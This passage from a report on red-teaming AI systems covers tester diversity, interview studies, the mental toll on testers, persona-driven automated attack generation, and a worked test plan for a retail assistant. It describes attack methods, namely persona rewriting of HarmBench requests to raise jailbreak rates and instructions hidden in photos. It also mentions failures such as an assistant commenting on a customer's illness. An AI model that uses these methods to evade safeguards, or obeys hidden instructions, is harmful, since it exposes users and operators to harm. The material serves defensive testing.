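Involving people in testing is not enough to prevent blind spots. In Gaikwad's examples from cryptography and medicine, the experts who judged the ciphers and ran the drug trials had blind spots, and people wrote the English benchmarks that Gaikwad criticizes.

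Human testers also often work from a list. Of the manual exercises that Feffer and colleagues classify by target, 21 named specific categories of harm and only five were open-ended. In *STAR* (2024), testers received a rule, such as one against bullying, and chose a topic on which the chatbot might break it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer's internal open-ended red teaming at 10%. That developer required expert human testers but asked them to look for failures within set categories, such as biased or disallowed outputs.

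Who the testers are and how much freedom they have therefore matter more than whether a person types the prompts. Microsoft brings in specialists for this reason, and Gaikwad wants evaluators who know places that the developers don't. Ten more testers with the same background and instructions would make more attempts but would probably add few failures to the list.

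## What red teamers say about automation and the division of labor

Whether testers can look beyond a list of harms depends partly on their employers. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China for *Organization Matters*, all of whom did red teaming of generative AI or worked closely with it. They used the first two interviews to refine their questions, leaving 15 for the formal study. Of those 15, six worked for technology companies, five did research at universities, two worked for outside red teaming firms and two worked on government projects. More than half had less than a year's experience. Twelve worked mainly with text models and eight tested image models, but only two tested video and two tested audio.

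### Why they hoped for automation but did not rely on it

Eleven of the 15 had high hopes for automated red teaming but did not rely on the tools available, which they described as inaccurate, weak or unsuited to their needs. One, who oversaw a social media bot, said people still had to review harmful content that the tools couldn't evaluate.

Interviewees had more success using automation to generate attacks. A tester at an outside firm needed large amounts of convincing misinformation but could find little online, so they had ChatGPT rewrite each example in many ways. The whole team adopted the method. Another interviewee wanted experts from different fields to write the first examples and principles for software to build on.

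Ren and colleagues did not test the tools, so "not accurate" is the users' opinion. The tools were probably also much weaker than recent attackers such as GPT-Red. The interviews are good evidence of why some red teamers distrust automation, but not of how many do. The sample came from social networks and referrals, and even in a random sample, 11 of 15 (73%) would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 45% to 92%.

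Interviews also depend on what people remember and are willing to say. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), which interviewed 22 practitioners, reduced this problem by asking them about datasets and articles they had already published. This approach is harder to use with company red teams, whose work is mostly confidential.

### Limits that more software would not remove

Many of the problems in Ren's interviews came from timing and management, and had little to do with whether people or programs wrote the prompts. Eleven interviewees said red teaming began only after developers had built the software, and four said it began just before release. By then, fixing a basic design flaw is expensive, and managers may not want to hear about it. One outside team found that it could pause the sensors feeding an AI weather system, and furious leaders ordered the team to stop. Another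 tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that the defenders should win.

Automating attacks doesn't help if managers suppress the findings. It could help with the problem of testing too late, because a developer can repeat an automated test at every stage of development much more easily than a manual exercise that takes weeks.

Few of the interviewees used research on the product's users, and when Ren and colleagues asked whom they were protecting, the answers were vague. Managers could fix this by arranging contact with users, and one company recruited aggressive users as testers. Automation alone would not give red teamers this knowledge of users.

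Some organizations also gave people work better suited to software. A tester on a government project received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and had to check whether the chatbot would reproduce them. At two minutes per term, one attempt at each would take 133 to 167 hours. People who look only for listed terms miss the same problems a program would, and they work more slowly.

### The psychological cost of volume

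Reading and writing disturbing material limits manual testing, and better management can only partly fix this. The closest well-studied job is content moderation. Moderators often have 10 to 30 seconds to decide whether a post is acceptable, sometimes thousands of times a shift, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*. Red teamers may see less material, but *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that their work carries its own risks because they role-play and help create the harmful content.

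In mid-2023, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (*AURA*, 2024) surveyed 67 people employed to moderate, label or test content, including nine red teamers, and interviewed 22, including seven who did red teaming. The red teamers in the survey handled such content for a median of 15 hours a week and 1.5 hours at a stretch. Across the whole group, people with more weekly exposure tended to sleep worse (correlation 0.36), as did those who worked in longer stretches (0.43). Nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare on average. These correlations can't show that exposure caused the poor sleep, and most of the group were moderators.

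The interviews also showed a problem more specific to red teaming, distress from acting against one's own values, which Zhang and colleagues call moral injury. The better people were at getting a model to produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves. One red teamer had studied white supremacist blogs to learn how their writers talk. Another liked using prewritten prompts because it was reassuring not to have come up with them. All the workers surveyed had access to professional support such as therapy, but only five of the nine red teamers had used it.

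*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) measured participants' distress before and after a single session. The 20 participants were students and graduates of South Korean regional universities, whom many Koreans stereotype as inferior. For up to 45 minutes, the participants tried to get chatbots to express that stereotype, and they judged 52 of their 82 attacks successful.

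Distress rose by 1.08 standard deviations of the individual changes, a large effect. Participants also became more conscious of stigma and thought less of their group, although their personal self-esteem did not change significantly. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five participants whose reactions worried them. But many participants also felt empowered, and 14 wanted more time.

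The study had no control group, so some of the increase in distress could have come from doing a demanding task on video while researchers watched. It also measured distress immediately after the task, and no participant later reported that it had lasted. On the other hand, Kim and colleagues had excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, and paid red teamers repeat such sessions for months.

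Hiring more testers doesn't increase the time each person can safely spend on this material. In the earlier illustration, ten people working full time could finish 2,360 hours of testing in about six weeks. At 15 hours a week each, they would need almost 16 weeks. The 15-hour figure comes from nine people's reports and isn't a proven safe limit, and many tests, such as those for invented facts, aren't disturbing. But recruiting is hardest for the most distressing tests. The people best able to recognize a stereotype are often its targets, and few of them may be willing to elicit it all day.

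Employers can reduce the harm. Ganguli and colleagues gave their crowdworkers specific warnings and paid them for their time instead of setting quotas. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) suggests breaks, mood monitoring and letting testers choose or refuse topics. Most companies in Ren's interviews offered no formal psychological support. One interviewee said managers had gradually moved all testing for AI-generated pornography to women after men complained or left. Good precautions take time, so a company that adopts them will get fewer attempts from each tester.

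With automation, people no longer have to write harmful prompts, but they may still have to read most of the harmful replies. In the earlier example of a scorer that is 99% accurate, someone who reads only the flagged replies still sees nearly all the real failures, and half the replies they read are harmful, up from one in a hundred. To reduce exposure, a team also has to stop reading near-duplicates once it has confirmed a failure.

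### Personas as a way to share the work

People can guide automated attacks by describing who is supposed to be making them. The 2026 version of *PersonaTeaming* adds such descriptions, called personas, to RainbowPlus, a program that rewrites harmful requests to fit different pairings of risk and attack style. A persona supplies a background, a vocabulary and often a motive. A person can choose one in advance, or the software can generate them:

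1. It takes a request from HarmBench and invents a persona to suit it, either an expert attacker or an ordinary user.
2. A language model scores the new persona and the current one from 0 to 1 for how well they fit the request.
3. The software keeps the persona with the higher score, or the new one if they tie.
4. It rewrites the request as that persona might put it, sends it to the target and has a language model judge the reply.

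The experiments used up to 150 requests and six GPT, Gemini and Qwen models. The table gives averages across the six models. A higher variety score means the prompts repeated fewer words.

| Method | Successful attempts | Variety score |
|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| With a historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| With a political strategist | About 21% | 0.553 |
| With a stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 |
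| With a yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| With generated experts | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| With generated ordinary users | 16.0% | 0.670 |

Expert personas made attacks more successful, and generating new personas avoided the loss of variety that came with reusing a single expert. But two requests for the same thing in different words count as varied. All the requests came from HarmBench, so the personas helped search an existing list of harms but did not add to it. GPT-4o rewrote the requests, judged the replies and was also one of the targets.

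Eleven practitioners who evaluate or red team AI systems then tried an interactive version. They spent about 10 minutes rewriting prompts by hand, 10 minutes using preset risks and attack styles, and 30 minutes writing personas and editing the results. All but one wrote a persona based on themselves. They were more reluctant to escalate harmful content in the first person than through an invented character, which gave them some distance. That distance might reduce moral injury, but the study did not measure distress.

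Participants who edited more of the generated prompts had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). People who spent their half hour writing personas may simply have had less time to attack. With 11 people, one miscounted success could also affect the correlations, and the paper reports no successes for one participant in one place but a jailbreak in another. Because everyone used the three methods in the same order and had the most time with personas, the study can't show that personas worked better than the other two.

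Many participants said the software gave them ideas they would not have considered, even when they didn't follow its suggestions exactly. But one said that most of the generated prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group. A persona can therefore give a tester ideas, but it is a poor substitute for someone who belongs to the group.

### Deciding who does what

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) divide a whole test between people and software. They based the division on earlier research and 15 consultations with three industry practitioners, and built a system for testing shopping assistants.

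| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Choose what to try | Software suggests, the tester decides |
| Read the reply and decide whether to continue | The tester alone |
| Identify failures | Software flags, the tester decides |
| Write the report | Software drafts, the tester edits |
| Group findings from many tests | Software alone |
| Decide which findings matter | A practitioner alone |

Seventy-one students, most of whom had never done red teaming, each spent 12 minutes testing a shopping assistant with the software's help and 12 minutes without it. About half started with each version. The average success rate was 4.0% of attempts without help and 14.2% with it. Thirty students did better with help and six did worse, while the other 35 had no successes either way.

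With the software, individual students also tried more attack strategies, 3.3 on average instead of 2.5. As a group, however, they had already covered every strategy and every type of failure without it. The software spread known ideas among more people, which might be more useful to a company with two or three testers than to one with 71.

The higher success rate may partly reflect how the students judged the replies. They decided for themselves whether an attack had succeeded, and software flagged possible failures only in the assisted version. In that version, even the prompts students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time, compared with 4.4% of all attempts without help. The students may have learned from the software's suggestions, or the flags may have led them to count more replies as failures. Park and colleagues acknowledge that experts could separate the two explanations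 by judging the conversations without knowing which version produced them.

The students seem to have relied heavily on the software. It flagged 275 of 310 assisted attempts, and the students entered the same type of failure as the software for 264 of those. They submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports without changing a word. Yet they counted only 51 attempts as successes, so they can't have treated most flags as proof of a successful attack. They may have accepted the labels because correcting them took effort. Giving people the final decision does not ensure that they judge independently.

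Four practitioners in e-commerce also reviewed the system. They wanted to know what the tests had covered, to replay successful attacks after a fix, and to check whether the attacking software was up to date. One said, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents." Interviews with four people can identify missing features, but they can't establish whether the system would find more serious failures in regular use. Several of the researchers work at eBay, so the tasks were at least relevant to a real marketplace.

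### One full cycle for a customer service assistant

Suppose an appliance retailer has an assistant that accepts text and photos and replies in text. The retailer wants to test six harm categories in two modalities (text alone and text with a photo) with five attack strategies, which makes 60 combinations. At 59 attempts per combination, the retailer needs 3,540 attempts, which would take 118 hours by hand. The table shows one way to divide the work, using assumed times.

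| Step | Who does it | Amount | People's hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the harms | Complaints staff, an electrician and customers | Six categories | 20 |
| Write the first probes | Testers | 120 probes | 20 |
| Generate variants | Software, with a person checking 100 | 3,540 attempts | 3 |
| Score the replies | Software | 3,540 replies | 0 |
| Check doubtful cases | Testers and the electrician | 537 replies | 18 |
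| Extend the list | Testers without a list | Open exploration | 10 |

The people naming the harms start with what could go wrong for a customer. Their list includes dangerous repair advice, false promises of refunds, leaks of other customers' records, worse service for people who write in a dialect, abusive replies, and obedience to instructions hidden in a photo.

Testers then write ten probes for each harm in each modality, drawing on real complaints and taking their own photos. Software applies the five strategies, rewords the text, and crops or darkens the photos. It uses a loop like PyRIT's when a test needs a conversation. A person checks whether 100 of the variants still test the intended harm. Because all the variants come from 120 probes, they are weaker evidence than 3,540 independent attempts would be.

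The team can do some of the scoring without a language model, by planting fake customer records and searching the replies for them, and by comparing promised refunds with the store's policy. A language model scores the repair advice and other harms that depend on meaning. Suppose that 2% of all replies are real failures, and that the scoring catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless replies. It will flag about 237 replies, of which 64 are real failures, and miss seven other failures.

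People read all 237, mixed with 300 randomly chosen replies that the scorer passed. They record their own verdicts before seeing the scorer's, which guards against the easy acceptance in Park's study. The electrician decides the cases that the other testers can't. Including passed replies also makes the reading less unpleasant. The 300 passed replies have only about a 49% chance of including any of the seven failures the scorer missed. But if the scorer had missed 35 failures because it didn't recognize one type of dangerous repair, they would have about a 96% chance of including at least one.

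Finally, testers use the assistant without working from a list. One sends a photo of a broken kettle with a medicine bottle in the background, and the assistant remarks on the customer's illness. Nobody had listed intrusive comments about photos, and a search for planted records would not have flagged the remark. The testers add such comments as a seventh category and write new probes for them.

*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) describes software that could help with this last step. When users mark a reply as wrong and explain why, the software generates similar cases for them to label and keeps all the cases for testing later versions of the assistant's instructions. In a study, 16 people built larger test sets with this software than with a simpler tool. Users still have to recognize that the first reply is wrong.

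The first round takes people about 71 hours, compared with 148 if they name the harms, make every attempt and explore the product by hand. Automation saves more time when the retailer tests a repaired version. The seventh category brings the total to 70 combinations and 4,130 attempts, which would take 138 hours by hand. Software can repeat them all, leaving people about 19 hours of checking if the error rates stay the same. The testers should also spend another 10 hours exploring without a list, in case the repair has caused a new kind of failure.
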